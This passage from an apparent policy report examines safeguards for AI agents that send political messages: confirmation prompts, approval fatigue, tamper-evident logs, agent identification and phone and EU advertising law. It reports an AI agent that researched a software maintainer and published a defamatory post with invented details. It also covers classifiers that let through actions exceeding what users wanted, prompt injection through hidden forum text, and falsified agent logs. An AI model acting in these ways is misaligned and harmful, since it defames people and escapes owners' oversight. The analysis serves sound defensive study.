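Stricter registration seems to help. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues opened accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts they created this way. They could not automate registration on VKontakte, which accepts new users only through its mobile app. They interpreted higher account prices partly as a sign of stronger defences, and VKontakte accounts were by far the most expensive. At the VKontakte price, 1,044 accounts would cost about €750.

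Platforms could also give new accounts low limits and raise them as the accounts age. These limits would suit most honest newcomers, but not a residents' group that forms a week before a vote and wants to post often. Suppliers can wait for their accounts to age, as the makers of the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan probably did, so a platform that trusts older accounts more would also have to look for those that have never been active.

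## Human confirmation before a message goes out

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent submitted. The agent's owner later wrote that they had not looked at the post before it went up. A person who read the draft could have stopped it, while caps on spending and volume would not have, because it was a single free post.

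### What the agent's owner had approved

Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to vouch for any new code, so Shambaugh treated the rejection as routine. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and wrote a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It answered the rejection with a link to the post, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog that week.

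Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that security specialists would call the incident an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", but it was closer to a personal attack. One agent was arguing about one piece of code, and nothing suggests that a government or a paying client was involved. The agent's post still had some effect on opinion. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

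The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the owner described telling the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack. The owner also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, since the rest of the statement describes the opposite.

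According to this account, the owner had given the agent standing permission to publish whatever it liked but had not approved this particular post. After the post appeared, the owner told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

Nobody can verify the statement, because the owner is anonymous and has released no activity logs. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the owner's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. He thought the research and long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand.

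A confirmation prompt might not have prevented the attack. The agent was already bringing comments to its owner, who had told it to stop asking. A prompt would have worked only if the owner had been unable to switch it off and had then read the draft and objected to it.

### How an agent stops and asks

Confirmation requires the software around the model to interrupt the agent's loop. Google describes the sequence in its instructions for developers whose agents operate a browser or a computer:

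1. The model proposes an action, such as clicking "Send".
2. A safety system classifies the action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation.
3. If it needs confirmation, the developer's app shows the user an explanation and waits.
4. If the user agrees, the app performs the click and tells the model that the user approved it.

The third step depends on the developer. Google's sample code has a placeholder there that prints the explanation and continues without waiting for an answer. If a developer copied it unchanged, the app would approve every request automatically.

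An agent should ask for confirmation just before it sends a message. Google advises developers to have the agent write the whole message and stop just before it clicks "Post", so the user can read the finished text. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends asking immediately before the risky step and explaining the action and the risk. In ChatGPT, an approval card describes the app and the proposed action. For the library volunteer, a good card would show the final text, the account that will send it and the number of recipients, because a box that reads "Send email?" gives her nothing to review.

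An approval can cover one action, a batch of actions, or all future actions of a certain kind. ChatGPT's "Allow once" button covers one action. OpenAI tells developers they may group several imminent, well-defined actions into one confirmation, but shouldn't include unclear future steps. The volunteer could therefore approve thirty finished letters to lapsed members at once, but not the agent's future answers to members who reply.

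A standing rule applies to messages that haven't been written yet. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* explains how to set up a task that runs whenever a certain kind of message appears in Slack, a workplace chat service. The user reviews the trigger, condition and instructions during setup, and the task can then run many times. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises against scheduling important or sensitive actions, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. The agent MJ Rathbun had a standing rule to blog frequently, with no limit on subject, which allowed it to write about a named person.

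### Policies for sending, posting and buying

OpenAI and Google still rely mainly on asking the user to confirm, while Anthropic has started to replace user confirmation with an automated check. Their current rules are in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the two developer guides.

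| Product | Sending and posting | Buying | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide for developers | Ask right before each action | Ask right before payment | Developers have to build the prompt themselves |
| ChatGPT's connected apps | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting | Some apps offer "Allow all actions" |
| Google's tool for developers | Ask before the final click | Ask before the final click | Developers can disable some safety policies |
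| Chrome's auto browse | Aims to ask before sending | May ask the user to complete the payment | Google doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will work |
| Claude apps in auto mode | An automated check allows or blocks the action | The same check | Users can choose another mode |

OpenAI's guide for developers is the strictest about messages. A user's first request can authorise the agent to log in to a site or upload a file, but the agent should still ask before sending or posting anything on the user's behalf. ChatGPT's own app settings are looser, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with a middle option that approves "low-risk" actions automatically. OpenAI lists sending an email or a comment among the actions that may need extra review, so a user who picks the middle option can't be sure which messages will be sent without their approval.

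OpenAI explains that in a managed workplace account, administrators set the default level for everyone, and members don't get the "Always allow" button for app actions. That could suit the Friends of the Library, whose chair could require approval for every email without a hurried volunteer being able to remove the requirement with one click.

9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google launched auto browse in January 2026, users had to press the "buy" or "post" button themselves. Google's help page now uses weaker wording, such as "aims to ask". Google also sells Gemini Spark, an assistant that can keep working while its user sleeps. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* describes it as designed to ask before it spends money or sends emails. But Android Authority reported that a leaked welcome screen warned Spark could sometimes make purchases or share sensitive information without asking.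 Both descriptions can be accurate, since a system designed to ask may still fail to recognise when it should.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its programming agent, on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a language-model classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous. Claude then looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's announcement contains no separate rule for emails, posts or purchases.

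### How carefully people review

Anthropic made the change because people were approving almost everything. Its earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

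In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

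The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed and may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let Claude run longer without interruption. But neither point explains why the same kind of tester, in the same artificial setting, did so much worse after 50 prompts.

Many users avoid reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the confirmation prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

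Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some surely do so because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger. Still, people seem to engage more with one substantial decision than with a long series of small ones.

These figures all come from programming, and a message is usually easier to judge than a shell command. The volunteer may not know what a line of code will delete, but she knows what day the library vote is. The classifier may not have that information. Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the web pages or files the agent has read, to prevent hidden instructions or the agent's own arguments from swaying it.

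Suppose the volunteer asks her assistant to email supporters about the vote without mentioning the date, and hidden text on the forum makes the assistant write the wrong date. The classifier would be checking an email she had requested, with no calendar to compare the date with. Anthropic separately scans incoming text for hidden instructions and might catch the attack that way. If it didn't, the volunteer would be the best remaining check, provided she still read the emails before approving them.

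The classifier also sometimes misjudges how much a user has agreed to. In Anthropic's earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. "Let people know about the meeting" could cause the same error, since it might or might not authorise an email to all 2,000 supporters. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

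### Reviewing 2,000 messages

Suppose the assistant writes a personal message to each of the library group's 2,000 supporters, mentioning their nearest bus route or events they attended. If the volunteer needs 20 seconds to read and approve each message, the batch takes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 seconds. That is about 11 hours, or about an hour and a quarter a day over the nine days before the vote.

Much of that effort would be wasted. If she tired as the testers did, she would catch about one fault in twenty for most of the batch. She would still be likely to notice a false date repeated in every message, because she would have so many chances, but she would probably miss a single message that revealed one supporter's address to another.

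Someone who reads messages one by one can also miss some mistakes. If she meant to write only to the thirty lapsed members, each of the 2,000 messages might look acceptable even though the list is far too long.

Instead, she could approve the template, the recipient list and a random sample of the messages. She might spend five minutes on the template and ten on the list, checking how many people are on it and how the assistant chose them. Reading 50 sampled messages would take another 17 minutes, for a total of just over half an hour.

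Checking a random sample of messages is a more reliable way to find common faults than rare ones. If 5% of 2,000 messages contain a fault, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them more than 92% of the time. If 1% do, the chance falls to about 40%, and if only one message does, it falls to 2.5%. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault when she sees it, which is more likely when she reads 50 messages than when she reads all 2,000.

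Ordinary software can then check that every message contains the approved date and web address, that every recipient is on the approved list, and that nobody has changed the text since the volunteer approved it. These checks work best when the template leaves little for the model to write. The volunteer has approved nearly every word if the model fills in only a name and a bus route, but little more than a topic if it writes three new paragraphs for each person.

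This method doesn't work for conversations. If 500 supporters write back and the assistant answers each of them six times, there are 3,000 replies that nobody could have drafted in advance. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take her nearly 17 hours. She could have the assistant answer only common questions with approved text, such as the opening hours of the polling station, and pass the rest to a person. That would also remove most of what makes an AI persuasive in conversation. The library group would lose little, but a business that sells automated conversations would be reluctant to accept this limit.

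### When the person approving is the deceiver

Confirmation protects the person whose account the agent uses, but it gives recipients no say. It lets the volunteer stop an email she never intended to send. It would not stop the property developer, who would approve every post by the forty invented residents. A committee approved material in the MEK-linked operation, and the Zurich researchers reviewed their AI's comments before using them to deceive Reddit users.

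Google's sample instructions for developers show the same limitation. They require an agent to get the user's permission before impersonating anyone, including by "posting as someone else". This helps when the agent would otherwise impersonate somebody without its user's knowledge, but not when the user asked for the impersonation, because only the user can refuse permission. Google separately tries to make its agents recognise and decline prohibited tasks, whether or not the user approves them.

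An operator who builds their own system can also leave out the confirmation prompts. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Shambaugh pointed out that no central company could shut down such agents.

Supporters can argue that confirmation would still slow a campaign, but it takes more time from a conscientious volunteer than from a deceiver, unless the platform demands something harder to rush or automate, such as the fingerprint that AP2 can require for purchases. In the network that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, requiring a person to approve each like, share or comment would have restored some of the labour that Claude had saved. But the 11 hours in the library example are spent reading. An operator who doesn't care what the messages say can click once a second and finish all 2,000 in 33 minutes. Even a careful operator could hire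 a reviewer at £12 an hour for roughly £130.

The stronger reply is that approval establishes who is responsible. If MJ Rathbun's owner had pressed "publish", they could not have presented the attack as the agent's own decision. They would have had to admit approving it, either knowingly or without reading it. Google already tells Chrome users that they are responsible for what the browser's agent does, including unexpected purchases. A recorded approval would make it harder for users to claim that the agent's action surprised them.

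Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. If the volunteer clicks through 2,000 messages and one of them leaks a supporter's address, the record will show that she approved it. Yet the company that designed the process could have predicted, from experiments like Anthropic's, that she would miss it. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for the template, the list and the sample, which she had a real chance to check, and the company for sending exactly what she approved.

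Requiring approval makes a deceptive operator accountable only if someone can find out who approved the message. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. MJ Rathbun's owner had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A platform could partly solve this problem by accepting an agent's posts only if a verified person had authorised the agent, as South and colleagues proposed. MJ Rathbun's owner would then have had to give a real name before the agent published anything, and might have taken more interest in what it was writing.

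## Tamper-evident logs

MJ Rathbun's owner denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh but released no activity logs, so nobody could check the denial. An ordinary log wouldn't have settled it, because the owner could have edited the file before publishing it. A tamper-evident log exposes such edits if someone else holds a small piece of information about the log from before the change.

### What to record

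Suppose a supporter complains that the library group emailed her the wrong voting date. To find out what happened, the group would want a record with eight items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | The volunteer, through her account with the newsletter service |
| Instruction | "Tell lapsed members about the vote" |
| Audience | The list of thirty lapsed members |
| Content | The text of the email, or a fingerprint of it |
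| Tool call | The exact request to send, with its list and text |
| Approval | The volunteer approved this text for this list |
| Time | 18:53 on the day of sending |
| Platform's receipt | The newsletter service's confirmation that it accepted thirty emails |

The receipt is especially valuable because neither the volunteer nor her software wrote it.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing records capture isolated system events without consistently showing who delegated a task or what the user intended. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard written with engineers from OpenAI, Amazon and Okta, would require tamper-evident records that include the agent, the user, the requested action and the time. But the minimum fields don't include details such as the recipient, so an entry containing only "send email: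 allowed" would look the same whether the assistant wrote to thirty people or 2,000. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out the same gap in the draft's successor.

### A chain of three entries

The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from any data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash if the hashing method is sound. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a 32-byte hash, whether the input is one word or a whole book.

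In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant drafts the notice | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Volunteer approves the notice for 30 people | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Assistant emails 2,000 people | b94a | 52d8 |

The log shows that the assistant went far beyond what the volunteer had approved. If the company that made the assistant tried to blame her by changing "30" to "2,000" in entry 2, anyone who recalculated that entry's hash would get a different value, such as e60f. Entry 3 would still list the previous hash as b94a, so the chain would be broken.

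The company could make the log consistent again by putting e60f into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash too, which might come out as 1fa3. But if the volunteer had saved the original final hash, 52d8, she could show that somebody had rewritten the log. Without a copy held elsewhere, a hash chain gives little protection against whoever keeps the log.

### Merkle trees, checkpoints and witnesses

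Checking one entry against the last hash in a long chain means working through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, a program hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash for the whole log, called the root.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the log's keeper supplies only D and AB. The checker hashes the entry to get C, combines it with D to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the result matches the root, the entry is in the log. The proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, three for eight, and one more for each further doubling. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the proof is 640 bytes, and the checker doesn't have to see any of the other million messages.

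The checker does need to trust the root, so the log's keeper regularly publishes a checkpoint that states the root and the number of entries. The keeper signs it with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A second kind of proof shows that the keeper has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint, without changing or removing any.

A dishonest keeper might still show one log to the volunteer and another to an investigator, each with valid proofs. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that each new checkpoint extends the last one they saw before signing it. If the volunteer and the investigator both require signatures from the same honest witnesses, the keeper can't show them conflicting logs.

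### What websites already do

Certificate Transparency has applied these ideas to the web for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's site. If an organisation that issues certificates gave one to an impostor, visitors would be unlikely to notice. Issuers therefore submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

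The log returns a signed timestamp for each submitted certificate, which amounts to a promise to include it. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof of inclusion. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the IETF, which develops many internet standards, treats failure to provide that proof as evidence that the log is operating incorrectly. A newer IETF draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), would put the proof of inclusion in the certificate itself, along with signatures from outsiders who check the log.

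The system works largely because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject most public certificates that come without these timestamps, so an impostor who avoids the logs gets a nearly useless certificate. Agents face no equivalent check, since a post on the town forum appears whether or not anybody logged it. A platform could require proof of logging for every post that arrives through its official programming interface, but it would still have to recognise agents that use the ordinary website. Some of what agents send, such as an email to a supporter, is also not meant to be public, unlike a certificate.

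### What a log for agents costs

Computing requirements are not a serious obstacle to tamper-evident logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder that chains an agent's actions, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and publishes each tree's root on a blockchain, a public record that many computers jointly maintain. In tests with simulated agents, a typical entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

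At those rates, logging the library group's 2,000 emails would take a tenth of a second, use a megabyte of storage and cost about five cents. *AuditWeave* (2026), a similar tool without a blockchain, recorded about 44,600 entries a second on one processor core.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees revealed that edit too. Neither method could detect a second, internally consistent version of the log. Once the researchers had published the Merkle roots, they caught every such copy because its roots didn't match the published ones.

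Publishing less often is cheaper but leaves recent entries exposed for longer. If an agent takes one action a second and the recorder publishes after every 100, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. Publishing after every ten would reduce that to ten seconds but raise the price for 100,000 entries to about $23.

Standards for agent logs are mostly early drafts, and they differ on who should sign the entries. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with a hash chain and optional signatures. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that registered the agent signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own history. But that log covers events such as the agent's creation and the withdrawal of its identity, which would reveal little about the messages it sent. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz,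 2026) would link the request someone authorised to the request the software sent. In the library example, that would expose a switch from thirty recipients to 2,000.

### A valid log can be false

A hash protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to an existing programming agent and making the agent's software record events falsely. In 14 runs the software left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

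Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar problem left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records suggested that anything was missing.

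Careful readers miss many alterations to an agent's records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, and a majority vote of human readers caught 37% of the changes. The best AI reader caught about half, with few false alarms. Comparing the agent's record with a second one kept outside its software worked much better. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copies of the exchanges matched the outside record exactly, so a provider could supply the second record. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined kept an outside record.

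Zhao used an invented case to explain what this means for a promise such as "a person approves every external email". A firm's agent keeps a signed hash chain that lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The chain is valid in all three situations. For another email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval.

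One unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim, if the server's records are complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would have captured every email, plus an approval for each. The library group could come close to this check by comparing the assistant's log with the newsletter service's list of sent messages.

Logs are therefore most useful to people who want to know what their agent did. If hidden text on the forum hijacked the volunteer's assistant, she could find the comment responsible in a log that includes what the assistant read, and use the audience field to see who needs a correction. But an intruder who takes over the whole computer can write false entries from then on, so she can trust only the history she had already committed elsewhere.

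The property developer could keep a perfect log of the forty invented residents and never show it to anyone. The developer could also log the posts of one real residents' association and run the invented residents from another computer. An auditor who saw only the association's log would find nothing wrong.

An operator might use a valid log as a defence. IntelEye said its fake accounts were for research. If it had published the hash of a research plan before buying them, it could now prove that the plan existed at the time. That would make its explanation somewhat more credible, but a company that expected to be caught could have prepared the same document.

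### Linking a message to an agent and its owner

An investigator who sees a suspicious post also needs to know whose log to ask for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to what agents produce and to the requests they send. An identifier might indicate only that an agent was involved, or it might point to a particular agent and an "agent card" listing its permissions, purpose and the people responsible for it.

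The public needn't see the name of an agent's owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to number plates, which let the authorities trace a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it when there is a legal reason to, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Few products had got that far by early 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. That signature lets the town forum confirm that a visitor is ChatGPT Agent, but the forum would still need OpenAI's help to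 learn which customer sent it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) suggests a way to trace agents that carry no identifier. Someone dealing with an unknown agent gives it distinctive text to read, and the model's provider searches its records for that text to find the account running the agent. This might have worked on MJ Rathbun if Shambaugh had put such text in a reply and the providers had agreed to search. It can't work if the owner runs an open-weight model at home.

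Identifiers also create risks for honest users. Chan, Wei and colleagues warned that stolen records could help attackers choose valuable agents to target and plant prompt injections on the websites those agents visit most. A developer whose agents are meant to pass as people also has no reason to attach identifiers to them.

### Whose records an investigator could get

| Holder | What the records can show | What they tend to miss | Main ways to obtain them |
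|---|---|---|---|
| User | Instructions, approvals and activity across several services | Whatever the user deleted or ran elsewhere | The user's cooperation, or a search of their devices |
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the model's answers | Work done on other models, and what happened after publication | Voluntary disclosure or a legal demand |
| Platform | Accounts, posts, recipients, connections and payments | The instructions behind a post, and often whether an agent wrote it | Voluntary disclosure or a legal demand |

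A provider's records can show who ran an operation as well as what they intended. In the September 2026 disclosures, Anthropic described Iranian operators who hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through other countries, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. The records are less useful for showing whether the content was delivered. The operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials had Claude ghost-write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

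Provider records aren't always available. Chan, Ezell and colleagues noted that some business customers can buy access with no logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A foreign investigator may also wait a long time for an answer, as Malaysia's regulator did. For self-hosted agents, the researchers suggested asking companies that rent out computing power to look for very large deployments. That would probably miss a network of 35 Instagram accounts, which needs little computing power.

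The platform's records are the hardest for an operator to avoid. An investigator looking for the forty residents should start with the forum's record of accounts and connections. Public pages can help too, as the near-simultaneous articles on the French agency's websites did. The user's own log is the least likely to help against a deceiver, but it is probably the best evidence for an honest person whose agent went wrong.

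Providers could also use checkpoints to make their disclosures easier to verify. The account of the 2025 network relies almost entirely on Anthropic's own statements. If a provider regularly published the root of its abuse records, it could later show a few of those records to a court or an independent researcher and prove that it hadn't altered them since publishing the root. The court or researcher would still have to judge whether the provider had picked a representative sample.

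### A list of political contacts

Logging everything an agent does for a campaign creates a record of who received political messages, who replied and what they said. The library group's log might reveal which council employees privately oppose their employer. In some countries, such a log could get people arrested. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian unit that used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In China, a user linked to the police got Claude to name ten private citizens as targets for "control". Agencies like these could use a log of an opposition party's conversations to choose targets.

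The risk of surveillance is a strong objection to requiring detailed logs of all political messages, especially as the people most likely to comply are honest campaigners. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned that governments and AI companies could abuse such records in this way. They recommended collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving each investigator only the information they need. A researcher might get totals, while a police force that wanted names would have to convince an independent adjudicator.

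A log that stores hashes of email addresses instead of the addresses themselves can still reveal who is in it. Someone with the email addresses of a town's 10,000 residents could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which ones match the log. To prevent this, the software can add a long, secret random number to each address before hashing it.

The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts the contents of each action with a separate key. An auditor investigating three emails out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. But the software derives these keys from a shared key for each group of actions, so a court or police force that obtains the shared key can read the whole group. The method limits what a cooperative owner has to reveal, but doesn't protect against a government that can demand everything.

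Deletion gives firmer protection and need not break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and records agents' requests on a separate computer, can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the log can still be verified. The library group could erase its messages once the deadline for challenging the vote passed. Nobody could then read what the assistant wrote to each supporter, but the log would still show when it sent the messages.

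## Laws on automated political messages

A property developer who runs forty invented residents has no reason to label their posts, get people's consent before contacting them or keep records that an investigator could use. A law can require all of this, but most existing rules cover only some ways of delivering a message. Four sets of rules from the United States and the European Union show how much the coverage varies:

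| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Delivery covered | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US phone law | In force; applied to AI voices since February 2024 | Calls in an artificial voice, or with a false caller number | The caller, with separate duties for phone companies |
| EU political advertising regulation | Fully applied since October 2025 | Paid placement and the choice of audience | Sponsors, agencies and publishers, including platforms |
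| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Applied since August 2026 | Conversations with AI and published AI content | Companies that supply AI systems, and professional users |
| California's bot law | In force since July 2019 | Automated accounts used to influence a vote | The person using the bot |

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The call urged them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

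The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, reconstructed the operation from emails and interviews. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and paid an acquaintance $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. Kramer gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and a start time of 6.15 pm, and told it to display the phone number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden. By 7.12 pm the company had placed 9,581 calls.

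People chose the audience, the time and the false number, and used AI only for the voice. An agent with access to a calling service could make all three choices, but the same phone laws would apply.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The act forbids calling a home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's "prior express consent", unless an exception applies (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). The restriction covers AI-generated voices even when a live person controls them (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024).

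*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that robocalls with AI voices remain legal if the caller follows the rules. A news release from the FCC (2024) overstated the law when it announced that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. The library group's assistant could phone supporters who had agreed to hear from it in an artificial voice.

Unlike the four technical controls, phone law requires consent from the person who answers. Human confirmation requires approval only from the sender.

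### What happened to Kramer and the phone company

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids knowingly sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It did not use the AI ruling, which came after his calls. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer did not contest the fine.

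WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought. Lingo also had to check its customers more thoroughly and follow strict procedures for authenticating caller numbers. Months earlier, the FCC had warned that other phone companies could block all of Lingo's traffic if it didn't curb illegal calls within 48 hours. Few companies could survive such a block for long, so the threat gave Lingo a strong reason to police its customers.

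An industry group traced the call to Lingo. Lingo identified the company that had sent it the traffic, and that company's records led to Kramer, who had told his acquaintance that nobody could trace the call. Ordinary business records were enough to identify him because they belonged to several companies, none of which he controlled.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges, although he admitted creating the robocalls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had said he wanted to show that AI needed regulation. The verdict is consistent with the fine, because the prosecutors had to prove different offences beyond reasonable doubt, while the FCC decided a case that Kramer never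 answered. Still, the false caller number was easier to penalise than the alleged voter suppression.

### Paid political adverts in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law, including at the local level. If the library's town were in the EU, the regulation would cover adverts about the vote.

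Every political advert must carry a label that names its sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the vote the advert concerns. The label must also show whether the advert was targeted and lead to a notice showing how much the sponsor paid and whether the money came from outside the EU. The sponsor must supply this information accurately for the publisher to display, and would remain responsible for a false declaration even if an agent had filled in the form.

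The rules on choosing an audience are stricter. An advertiser may target people online only with personal data it collected directly from them, and only if they gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. The Malaysian platform's voter profiles, which focused partly on race and religion, would therefore be unlawful for targeting adverts in the EU.

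Non-profit groups may write to their members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets the message. The library group could send its newsletter to everyone on the list, but to write only to parents who had signed up for story hour, it would need their separate consent.

The regulation also requires advertisers to tell people whether an AI system helped to target or deliver an advert, and to keep records of the methods and settings they used. These rules come closest to covering AI agents, but the regulation doesn't require advertisers to disclose that an agent wrote the advert or set the budget.

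In the three months before a vote, companies may provide political advertising services only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it, or EU-based organisations free of foreign control. Agencies and publishers must keep records of each sponsor, service and payment for seven years. In the last month before a vote, larger firms must hand over records within 48 hours of an authority's request. The regulation doesn't require anything like a tamper-evident log, though a sponsor can't easily rewrite records that a platform holds. It also doesn't cap spending or require a person to approve each advert, and it leaves campaign finance to other laws.

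National authorities can fine a sponsor or service provider up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. But the authorities depend heavily on what sponsors declare about themselves. A publisher must demand a correction if a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", and a competent deceiver will avoid obvious errors. An operator can also start with adverts that aren't political, as the network in France and Spain did before Meta removed it.

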